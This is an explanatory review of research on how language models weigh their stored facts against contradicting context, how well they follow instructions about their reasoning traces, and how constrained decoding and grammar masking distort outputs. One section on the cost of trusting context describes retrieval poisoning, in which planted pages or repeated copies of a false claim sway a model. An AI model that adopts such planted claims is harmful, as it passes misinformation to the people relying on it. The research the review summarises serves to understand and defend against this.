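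Many of the facts were obscure, which makes the rates above 90% less impressive. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so there was often no correct memory to override. However, Claude and GPT-5.5 also followed 98.7% of the false sentences about the best-known third of subjects. The drop in the second regime is harder to interpret because the prompt both included the model's earlier answer and announced a disagreement, and the announcement alone may have made the models more cautious. GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the user's message only reminded it of its earlier answer.

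*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested whether coherent passages are more persuasive, which Jeripity Venkata did not. In all 31 models tested, replacing a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more likely, typically by 19 percentage points. But coherence may not fully explain the increase. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, putting an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the claim and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. In some newer models, the same paragraph lowered the rate by up to 39 points.

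The wording of the question can matter even more. Fouilhé and colleagues asked for a capital city either as a plain question or by having the model complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Switching between the two changed how often Qwen3-14B answered from memory by 95 points. Larger models generally relied more on memory. Post-training had no consistent effect. It reduced answers from memory by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised them by 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. A figure for how often a model follows its context is therefore not very informative without the exact prompt.

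The wording of the claim matters too. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 ways of contradicting facts that each model knew. Commands beginning "Remember that", formal language and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive, while hesitant claims and reports of someone else's belief were among the least persuasive. An encyclopaedia entry that puts the tower in Berlin should therefore work better than a remark that the user's brother thinks it is there. Instruction-tuned models were usually harder to persuade than base models, although the tuned Qwen3-8B followed false claims 18.1 points more often than its base version.

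Researchers disagree about which facts are hardest to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that changeable facts, such as who holds an office, resist contrary context most consistently, and that changeability predicts resistance better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found instead that popularity predicted resistance well, while the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not predict resistance. The results probably differ because Jeripity Venkata's questions concerned stable facts, for which frequent edits rarely mean that the answer has changed. The Eiffel Tower's location is also stable, so popularity is probably the better predictor in that case.

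### Does the task explain the disagreement?

*Task Matters* seems to show much more resistance. Sun and colleagues first established what each model believed by asking the same question in several ways and keeping only consistent answers. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. The tasks were extraction, answering from the passage alone, answering from the model's own knowledge, reporting both views, and answering from two passages that disagreed.

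Conflict between the passage and the model's beliefs lowered performance on every task except extraction, for all six models. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that matched its beliefs. When told to use its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. An absurd contradiction lowered it less, to 71.8%.

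The results disagree partly because the tasks differed. Jeripity Venkata measured how often models adopted the passage's answer, whereas Sun and colleagues measured how often models did what the task required. A model that readily follows passages will do badly when the task calls for its own knowledge, so GPT-5.2's score of 33.7% is compatible with a high rate of following a single passage.

But the results differ even when the tasks are the same. When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer only 6% of the time in Jeripity Venkata's test, while GPT-5.2 got about two-thirds of the questions wrong in the other experiment. When told to use only the document, the models in one experiment complied almost perfectly, while those in the other lost accuracy. The task determines whether following the passage counts as success, but it doesn't explain how often models follow it.

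The materials may explain much of the rest. Jeripity Venkata used a single blunt sentence and, in the own-knowledge condition, warned that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues used full passages on questions that often had more than one defensible answer. Their models had to write an explanation before choosing from four options. A well-argued passage on a disputed question gives a model more reason to change its answer than a bare claim about a film's director. The two experiments also used different models. Sun and colleagues tried stronger and weaker instructions, which changed the scores but not the order of the conditions. Neither experiment varied the passages, questions and models one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

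### Reasoning from a false premise

When a model is asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, it has to suppress the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris to answer "Italy". Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this ability with yes-or-no questions about causes. In one example, the premise was that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question was whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth.

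GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored at least 90% when the premise repeated something they had already learned, 60% to 75% when it added something new, and close to the 50% expected from guessing when it contradicted what they had learned. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not solve the problem with contradictions. Fine-tuning it on 160 worked examples raised its score on new information to about 90% but helped only slightly with contradictions. Some of the questions are debatable. A person might also hesitate over the cactus question, since heavy rain could harm a cactus even in a growing desert.

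Post-training rewards commercial models for factual answers, which could explain why they ignore false premises. To remove this influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts. Each fact linked two items, as in (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris) and (Paris, country, France). The models learned to combine two links, or hops, to answer questions whose answers they had never seen. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions whose premise changed the first link, the second link or an unrelated one. The table applies this design to the Eiffel Tower example.

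| Premise | Correct country for the Eiffel Tower | Answer if the model ignores the premise | Answer if the model copies the new place from the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin (changes the first link) | Germany | France | Berlin |
| Paris is in Italy (changes the second link) | Italy | France | Italy |
| New York is in Canada (changes neither) | France | France | Canada |

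During fine-tuning, the small models quickly learned to copy the new item from the premise. This shortcut always works when the premise changes the second link, so accuracy on those questions was high early on. But the models never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though a third of the training examples were of this kind. They had learned to apply the premise without learning to recognise when it mattered. General forgetting does not seem to explain this failure, because the same models reached 100% on a new task that involved no conflict.

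Including counterfactual questions from the start of training worked much better. Accuracy then approached 100% even on the hardest type, and marking those questions with a special token made learning faster. This suggests that the skill is hard to add after a model has learned the facts. The result is encouraging but limited, since the models were tiny and few users can retrain a large model from scratch.

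The small models applied the premise too widely, whereas the commercial ones mostly ignored it. Yamin and colleagues suggest that factuality training explains the difference. This is plausible, but they did not compare a commercial model before and after that training.

A model can answer wrongly under an unfamiliar premise without falling back on a remembered fact. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. A question might then be about an invented tower in an invented city but require the same reasoning as before. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine models did significantly worse with the invented versions, and the largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points. Yet they rarely gave the answer from the original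 article. Familiar names seem to help models reason in some way other than supplying the answer.

Longer answers give a model more chances to stray from the premise. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) posed 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 graded each response by breaking it into a chain of causes and effects and checking whether the response supported each link. It also scored the response against a list of requirements for that question, and the final score was the average of the two. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and GLM-5.1 came last with 52.0.

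The same six models scored 90% to 93% on IfQA, a set of counterfactual questions with short answers, much better than the near-chance scores that Yamin and colleagues found for older models. They can evidently accept many false premises long enough to answer one question. The low scores on open-ended questions are not directly comparable, because the grading was deliberately strict and there was no human score for reference.

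Among responses that scored below 60, Wang and colleagues found missing or unsupported causal steps in 49% to 70%. Drift from the premise was less common, appearing in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak responses and 30% to 39% of the other models', so the low scores don't mainly reflect resistance. An essay about an Eiffel Tower in Berlin would drift if its tourists later strolled along the Seine. A prompt designed for causal reasoning raised GPT-5.5's overall score by only 2.6 points.

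### Copying heads and stored facts

In one explanation of knowledge conflicts, attention heads copy "Berlin" from the article, while feed-forward networks supply "Paris" from the weights. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, and the final logits depend on the balance between them. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) describes the storage of facts in feed-forward layers as a hypothesis from earlier research and notes that how models regulate copying is not well understood.

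*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the most direct evidence. The researchers studied cases in which Llama-2-7B-chat had accurate source documents but sometimes made claims that the documents did not support. They measured the use of context by comparing each new token with the parts of the document that an attention head attended to most, and the use of stored knowledge by recording how much each feed-forward network changed the model's predictions. In faulty answers, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads used the context less, and feed-forward networks in the later layers contributed more.

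These are correlations, so the team also intervened. Adding noise to the attention of copying heads, or amplifying the suspect feed-forward networks, disrupted correct answers more than the same changes made elsewhere. This supports a causal role for both parts. The model more often lost the document's information after the copying heads had attended to it than because they overlooked it. The experiment covered only one small model, and a model can make an unsupported claim without any conflict with a stored fact.

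Other experiments cast doubt on a clean division between heads that favour the context and heads that favour memory. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) disabled individual heads in Gemma-2b and measured the effect on questions about capital cities. Disabling one head raised the probability of the prompt's false answer by 0.13 when the false claim was a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the claim came in a coherent passage. Two of the four most influential heads reversed their effect in this way, so the same head may favour memory in one prompt and the context in another.

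Combining interventions was also unreliable. With a coherent false passage, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. Disabling the most useful head raised it to 0.12 and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues had more success by running the model twice. They saved the outputs of selected heads from the first run and added scaled copies of them in the second.

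There is less evidence for the feed-forward half of the account. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies contradictions within a model's stored knowledge, intervened only on attention heads and acknowledges that it left feed-forward networks largely unexamined. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, across several model families, the remembered and supplied answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network. This is consistent with the proposed mechanism, but also with others in which late layers determine the answer. The evidence supports the roles of copying and stored facts well as tendencies, but not as fixed functions of particular components.

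### The cost of trusting the context

A model that relies on its context will also rely on false context. Many assistants look up documents before answering so that they can give this week's opening hours for the Eiffel Tower instead of the hours in their training data. The same reliance on retrieved text would lead them to accept a page that puts the tower in Berlin, whether its author made a mistake or planted the claim.

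Methods that increase trust in the context do not distinguish between the two cases. *Task Matters* (Sun et al.) found that adding explanations to plausible contradictory passages helped models when the task was to answer from the passage and hurt them when it was to answer from their own knowledge. Repeating the passage helped about as much or more on the first task and distracted models less on the second, but in other tasks the remaining errors favoured whichever answer appeared most often. Someone may be able to exploit this effect by adding several copies of a false claim to a document collection.

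Strong prior knowledge only partly protects a model from false context. Even after giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 71% of the best-known facts in Jeripity Venkata's test. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, but has not tested this against deliberate attacks. The instruction's effect would also depend on the model, since DeepSeek V3 still followed the false sentence 71% of the time when told to ignore the document. Where the instruction did work, it could also lead a model to reject a correct update, such as a change in opening hours.

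## Instructions about how a model should reason

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, often thousands of words of working, before it answers. Some users want to control the trace as well as the answer. For example, a French maths teacher may want the trace in French so that her pupils can check each step. Models follow instructions about the trace much less often than instructions about the answer. Methods that force a trace into another language usually work, but they often reduce accuracy.

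### How training shapes the trace

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training raises the probability of every token in the attempts that end with the right answer. Because the program checks only the answer, the language, layout and habits of a successful attempt become more likely along with the steps that solved the problem. A correct solution in French or in capital letters would get the same reward, but training rarely reinforces such solutions if the model hardly ever writes them.

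Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, suggest that this kind of training explains why traces are hard to control, although they did not test this by comparing models before and after the training. Many smaller models also learn to imitate the traces of larger ones, which probably adds to the effect. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, note that most open datasets of reasoning traces are entirely in English. A few developers do train the trace itself. Mistral, for instance, rewarded its Magistral models for reasoning in a consistent language.

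### Familiar problems with a changed condition

In a classic puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the rabbits "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and calculated the usual sequence. Another prompt stated that its puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known problem about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

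Jang and colleagues call this behaviour reasoning rigidity. They tested it with 84 altered problems from mathematics competitions and benchmarks and 80 altered puzzles, and found three types of failure:

- In interpretation overload, the model keeps reinterpreting the question until the unusual condition disappears.
- In input distrust, it assumes that the condition is a typing or translation error.
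- In partial instruction attention, it follows only some of the conditions, often the last or most prominent.

To separate resistance from misunderstanding, the team had a language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each trace showed a correct understanding of the condition. They calculated accuracy only for the answers that passed this check. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 74.3% with its reasoning mode off and 38.3% with it on. It understood the condition in 84% of answers with reasoning off and 96% with it on, so misunderstanding does not explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell less, from 80.0% to 65.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed.

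Many of these failures developed gradually. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a trace with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held steady until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, this share grew as the reasoning went on, a form of reversion within a single response.

Suspecting a typing error is sometimes reasonable, since people do misquote famous puzzles. The team therefore tried three versions of a hint that the problem contained no errors. On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the best version raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 33.3% to 45.3%, without lowering it on the originals. Stopping the reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised accuracy on the altered problems to 53.7%, but reduced it on the originals from 75.4% to 31.1%. A short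 limit is therefore useful only to someone who already knows that a problem has been altered.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) reports a similar effect with trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are, to which the answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate when told to reason for longer, and in their traces they often named the paradox before applying its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate when the researchers added irrelevant mathematical sentences, probably because these made the paradox harder to recognise.

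### Six rules for the trace

*ReasonIF* tests instructions about the form of the trace instead of its content. Kwon and colleagues paired each of 300 maths and science questions with one of six rules: write in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use the JSON data format, use only capital letters, or use no commas. They applied each rule either to the trace or to reasoning written out in the main response. They tested six open models and used programs to check the results.

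On average, the models followed the rule in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of main responses. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking did best on both, with 25% and 78.7%. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capital letters, even though GPT-OSS-120B used JSON correctly in 75% of its main responses. The models could produce at least some of these formats, so inability probably doesn't explain all the failures.

Even the low scores include some success by chance. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 required English, so a model that always reasons in English would score 27% on that rule. The word limits were set so that GPT-OSS-120B would meet them about 20% of the time without any instruction. A model that ignored every instruction could score up to about 8% from these two rules. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11%, which is not much better.

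Models complied less on harder problems, where the maths teacher's pupils most need to follow the working. Across the five sources of questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance averaged 0.78. Each correlation rests on only five points, but the relationship remained positive after the team adjusted for trace length.

Telling a model that its trace had broken the rule and asking it to try again raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average, but no model reached 45%. The improvement was largest for word limits, partly because models tended to write shorter traces on the second attempt anyway.

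Fine-tuning had a clearer effect. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 238 of its own traces, rewritten to follow the rules. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. The share of traces in capital letters rose from zero to 35%, but the share in JSON reached only 9%. Training on another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. The training questions differed from the test questions, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

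### Forcing the language of the trace

*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on instructions to think in a particular language. The researchers translated difficult maths and science questions into ten languages and added an existing set of easier maths problems, giving 370 questions in 11 languages including English. In the first condition, the models received each question with only the instruction. In the second, the researchers also started the reasoning trace with a short prefill, "By request, I will start thinking in" followed by the name of the language, all translated into that language.

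The table shows averages over the 11 languages for the two largest models. AIME and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) are the difficult tests, and MGSM contains school arithmetic.

| Model and test | Traces in requested language, instruction only | Traces in requested language, with opening phrase | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, with opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distilled-R1 32B, AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
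| DeepSeek-Distilled-R1 32B, GPQA | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-R1 32B, MGSM | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, GPQA | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, MGSM | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

The opening phrase almost always produced the requested language, but both models lost about a third of their correct answers on AIME. Accuracy on school arithmetic changed little. Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less accuracy. On AIME, larger models lost a smaller share of their correct answers, but not always fewer percentage points. The larger Skywork model lost 15.2 points and the 7-billion-parameter version lost 14.0.

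Without the opening phrase, compliance depended heavily on the language. When the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was told to think in the language of the AIME question, it complied more than 96% of the time in Russian, Bengali, Telugu and German. The rate was 42% for Thai, 25% for Swahili, 9% for Japanese and 3% for French. The model reverted to English in nearly all the French cases and used Chinese in 80% of the Japanese cases, which native speakers confirmed. The amount of text online in each language can't explain this pattern, since French has far more than Telugu.

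The full-size DeepSeek-R1 also reverted to English when Qi and colleagues told it to think in French. But Kwon and colleagues found that the same model followed every language instruction in their test. They explicitly prohibited any other language, and some of their questions were much easier. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither team tested them separately.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to think in Japanese, Thai or Telugu, using 100 or 250 machine-translated solutions. The results below are for AIME, averaged over questions in all 11 languages.

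| Requested language | Traces in that language: before, 100 examples, 250 examples | Accuracy: before, 100 examples, 250 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 41.5%, 76.4%, 65.0% | 14.6%, 4.9%, 9.0% |
| Thai | 29.1%, 99.6%, 91.9% | 18.6%, 4.6%, 8.0% |
| Telugu | 15.8%, 99.6%, 100% | 24.3%, 0.2%, 0.8% |

The accuracy before fine-tuning comes mostly from reasoning traces in other languages, so it doesn't measure how well the model could reason in Telugu. The Japanese results show how much reverting to other languages can protect accuracy. After fine-tuning on 250 examples, the model thought in Japanese for 97% of the Chinese questions and answered 5.5% of them correctly. It thought in Japanese for only 1.7% of the Bengali questions and answered 21.1% of them correctly.

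But the change of language cannot explain all the damage. On school arithmetic, the model already reasoned in Telugu 94.6% of the time before the extra training. Training on 100 examples raised this only to 99.6%, yet accuracy fell from 31.7% to 5.5%. The training itself must have caused much of the drop, perhaps because there were so few examples or because their translations contained errors.

### Training a model to reason in many languages

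If poor training causes much of the loss, better training might avoid it. Mofakhami and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with Tiny Aya, a multilingual base model with 3.35 billion parameters. They trained two versions on the same underlying problems, one to reason in the language of the question and the other to reason only in English. The multilingual version learned from a large set of English reasoning traces, a few thousand translated traces in each of 44 other languages, and ordinary multilingual instructions without traces.

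The table compares the two versions on questions in languages other than English.

| Test | Score when reasoning in English | Score when reasoning in the question's language | Traces in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult maths (PolyMath) | 18.6 | 11.1 | 94.9% |
| Open-ended writing (MIST-OEG) | 85.3 | 85.8 | 95.2% |
| Following instructions (Marco-Bench-MIF) | 52.8 | 50.7 | 96.8% |
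| Everyday physical reasoning (GlobalPIQA) | 72.3 | 70.7 | 98.3% |
| Cultural knowledge (Macaron-MCQ) | 42.6 | 39.8 | 93.8% |

School arithmetic showed a similarly small loss. Training therefore removed most of the loss except in difficult maths, where the multilingual version still lost 40% of its score. Mofakhami and colleagues point out that their models were not trained with reinforcement learning, which helps with competition problems. That could explain why both versions scored poorly, but not why the multilingual one did worse. Errors in the translated traces are a more likely cause of the difference, though a small model may also be worse at maths in languages it has seen less often.

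They also tried forcing on Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size. When the user's message asked the model to reason in the language of the question, only 0.2% of its traces on difficult maths problems were in that language. Starting the trace with a translated phrase raised this to 87.6% but reduced the score from 39.8 to 27.6. This 31% loss is proportionally smaller than the trained model's, so training has no clear advantage over forcing on this kind of problem.

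The advantage of training was clearer elsewhere. Forcing lowered Qwen's writing score from 79.9 to 67.7, and many of its traces repeated the same text until they reached the token limit. But forcing raised Qwen's score for following instructions from 23.8 to 33.8. For languages with little text online, the forced model's accuracy was more than 25 points below the trained model's.

In a smaller experiment, Mofakhami and colleagues compared models trained on one, two or ten languages besides English. Training on more languages steadily raised the share of traces in the right language for languages that had no translated traces, with no loss of accuracy. But larger models released in 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, do not always reason in the user's language.

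A teacher using an existing model cannot retrain it, but she could let it reason in its usual language and ask it to explain its reasoning fully in French in the answer. Models are much more likely to follow instructions in their answers than in their reasoning. However, the explanation might leave out or change steps from the trace, so it would be a weaker check on how the model reached its answer.

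### Whether reasoning helps an override

Reasoning lets a model restate an unusual instruction and check a draft against it, but it can also lead the model back to a familiar solution. Models that reason generally scored higher on Inverse IFEval, which tests instructions that reverse training conventions. However, *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning often made instruction following worse.

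Li and colleagues tested 15 models on the ordinary IFEval and on ComplexBench, which combines several instructions that depend on one another. Asking models to reason step by step lowered scores for all but one of the models compared on IFEval and for every model on ComplexBench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

The large losses came mainly from prompting ordinary models to reason, while models trained to reason lost very little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its reasoning mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. The gaps on ComplexBench were less than one point. This makes the disagreement with Inverse IFEval much smaller, because the reasoning models it tested were also trained that way.

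Whether reasoning helps also depends on the type of instruction. Li and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning helped models produce valid JSON, use the letter q six times or leave off the final full stop. These rules go against ordinary writing habits, as do many in Inverse IFEval. Reasoning hurt when a model planned the content carefully but did not follow a simple limit, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

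Li and colleagues also found that models attended less to the words of the instruction when writing an answer after reasoning. This might explain the lower scores, but in Rana's experiment with forbidden words, attention looked much the same in successes and failures. Li's team trained a classifier to decide when a model should reason. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's IFEval score to 69.7%, still below its score with no reasoning.

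Gema and colleagues tested models on the three strong-prior tasks from the 2022 contest, varying the length of reasoning. Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on Resisting Correction, the copying task. On Memo Trap, which uses altered proverbs, it helped the two OpenAI models. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on that task with reasoning than without, but longer reasoning did not make it any worse. On Redefine, Claude improved with longer reasoning and the OpenAI models stayed about the same.

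OpenAI's models had no setting to switch reasoning off, so for them the experiment compared short reasoning with long reasoning. This is a slightly different test from the comparisons with reasoning switched off. Reasoning may also have usually helped here because the familiar solutions to these tasks are shorter than those to the altered puzzles. Completing a proverb with a new ending takes one step, whereas a puzzle about an infertile pair of rabbits invites a long, familiar calculation. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly by varying the length of the familiar solution while keeping the instruction the same.

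## Blocking and reweighting tokens during decoding

An instruction in the prompt changes a model's logits only indirectly, by an amount nobody can set in advance. Software that runs after the model computes its logits can change them directly by removing tokens, lowering their scores or combining the scores from two prompts, without changing the weights. This makes some overrides certain: the reasoning models that never wrote a trace in JSON when told to would write every trace in JSON if every token that broke the format had a probability of zero. Most of the problems with these methods arise because the software acts on one token at a time, while the user cares about the whole answer.

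### Removing tokens

Constrained decoding adds a step between the logits and the choice of a token. The software works out which tokens the rule allows at this position and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. After the softmax, the forbidden tokens have a probability of zero and the allowed ones share the whole probability in the same proportions as before:

*p*(token after masking) = *p*(token) / *Z* if the rule allows the token, and 0 if it does not

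*Z* is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. In a toy vocabulary, "So long and thanks for" can continue with "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). Banning "all" leaves a *Z* of 0.56, and dividing by *Z* raises the other three to about 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14.

Masking blocks the default but doesn't specify a replacement, so the model falls back on whatever it already ranked next. For example, *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an old post from the makers of the text game AI Dungeon, asks GPT-3 for the capital of France while penalising the tokens " Paris" and " par", the second of which can begin a lower-case spelling. GPT-3 answered "France is a country". A teacher who wanted a plausible wrong answer, such as "Lyon", would still have to ask for one.

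Banning a word, like banning the dash, usually takes several entries. OpenAI warns that capital letters can also change how a word splits into tokens, and that token IDs differ between models, so a ban list written for one model may block the wrong words in another.

### Phrases and grammars

Banning a phrase is harder, because its first token is usually innocent. A novelist who is tired of "voice barely above a whisper" doesn't want to lose the word "voice". *Antislop* (2025) describes a sampler that waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then returns to the position where the phrase began, lowers the probability of that first token and draws again. It can also suppress patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". The reduction depends on a strength *s* between 0 and 1:

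*p*(new) = *p*(old) · 10^(−10*s*)

This is the same as subtracting about 23*s* from the token's logit. Suppose the model begins the phrase with a probability of 0.98 and the only alternative has 0.02. The model still begins the phrase 83% of the time at a strength of 0.1, 33% at 0.2, and 0.5% at 0.4. If the sampler draws the same token again, it lets the phrase through to avoid an endless loop. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that a phrase with a strong prior is blocked, but it keeps the text coherent.

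Data formats need a stricter constraint called a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. A JSON grammar, for example, requires each object to open with a brace and each field's name to be in quotation marks. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, a program that reads the text so far and returns the tokens that could come next in a valid output. The software masks all other tokens. This works with greedy decoding or sampling, but it requires the probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which companies such as OpenAI did not give to outside developers. Several companies now run the constraint on their own servers.

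### How masking distorts the answer

The parser checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write it. Suppose a British railway's booking form accepts only the names of its stations. The model starts the destination with "New" 90% of the time and "York" 10% of the time. After "New", it completes the name of a real station, such as New Malden, only 1% of the time, and otherwise writes something invalid, such as "New York". After "York", it stops 90% of the time, which gives a valid answer, and otherwise adds something the form rejects, such as ", England".

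Both first tokens can lead to a valid station, so masking leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. Once the model has written "New", the mask removes "York" and only stations like New Malden remain. The alternative is rejection sampling: the model writes freely, and the software discards invalid answers until a valid one appears.

| Destination | Free generation | With masking | Valid answers from free generation |
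|---|---|---|---|
| York | 9% | 10% | 91% |
| A station beginning with "New", such as New Malden | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| Invalid, mostly New York | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

The model gives York ten times the probability of all the "New" stations combined, yet with masking, nine out of ten passengers are sent to places like New Malden. Rejection sampling preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid answers but needs about ten attempts to produce each one, and a long document under a strict grammar might need millions.

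In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this distortion in a real model. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted either 00000 or any five-digit string starting with 1. The grammar guaranteed the format, but the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. About half the time the model started with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

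### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues call the repair grammar-aligned decoding. Its target is the distribution that rejection sampling would produce, reached without discarding most of the attempts. To get there, the software has to multiply each token's probability by a second quantity before renormalising:

weight of a token = *p*(token) · *c*(text so far plus the token)

Here *c* is the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued from that point without constraints. In the railway example, *c* is 0.01 after "New" and 0.9 after "York". The weights are therefore 0.009 and 0.09, so "York" gets 91% of the probability. Ordinary masking amounts to setting *c* to 1 whenever a valid ending exists.

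Calculating *c* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is impractical, so Park and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm named ASAp. The first output comes from ordinary masking, so any improvement requires repeated sampling. After each output, the algorithm records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimate of *c* for that path. If the first answer was New Malden, the estimate for "New" is now 0.01, and the chance of starting the next answer with "New" drops from 90% to about 8%.

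ASAp's estimates provably converge on the right values, but convergence can be very slow. Mistral-7B was tested on 36 problems, with 2,000 samples for each. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363, because the bias from masking happened to favour the most likely answer. ASAp was correct 38% more often than masking over one family of problems and 73% less often over the other. Staying closer to the model's own distribution helps only if that distribution gives correct answers a high probability.

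Later methods try to get the benefit with less computation. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) treats masking and ASAp as two extremes of one procedure. After an error, masking goes back to the position just before it, while ASAp starts again from the beginning. The paper's own method goes back a variable distance, usually to a recent token where the model had several plausible options. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead changes the model by training it with the mask applied and rewarding it for complete outputs.

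*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates *c* with a very small model. The language model writes 1,000 answers without a constraint, and each is labelled valid or invalid. The small model learns to predict the label from the parser's current state and the next token. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of this prediction to each allowed token's logit. For the railway form, that would ideally mean subtracting 4.6 from "New" and 0.1 from "York".

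Mistral-7B's corrected outputs were four to five times closer to the target distribution than its masked outputs on 14 grammars for short formulas, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. The simpler version of the correction took 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output on a full grammar for database queries. Özgü and colleagues limited ASAp to 100 samples per grammar, so it had little time to converge. Plain masking remained the best method on one of their four database queries. They measured closeness to the model's preferences but did not report whether the formulas were correct. Methods that resample for every request remain slower. The one in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid output as the learned correction.

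### What a required format costs

All this work assumes that masking is the main reason structured answers are worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provided the first evidence that quality drops. It compared free-form answers with three ways of getting structured ones: an instruction, JSON mode, which forces valid JSON, and a two-step process in which the model answers in prose and the answer is then converted. The five models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, generally did worse on reasoning tasks as the restrictions became stricter. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free-form answers or better, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

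One cause was simply the order of the output fields. On a task of joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before doing any of the working.

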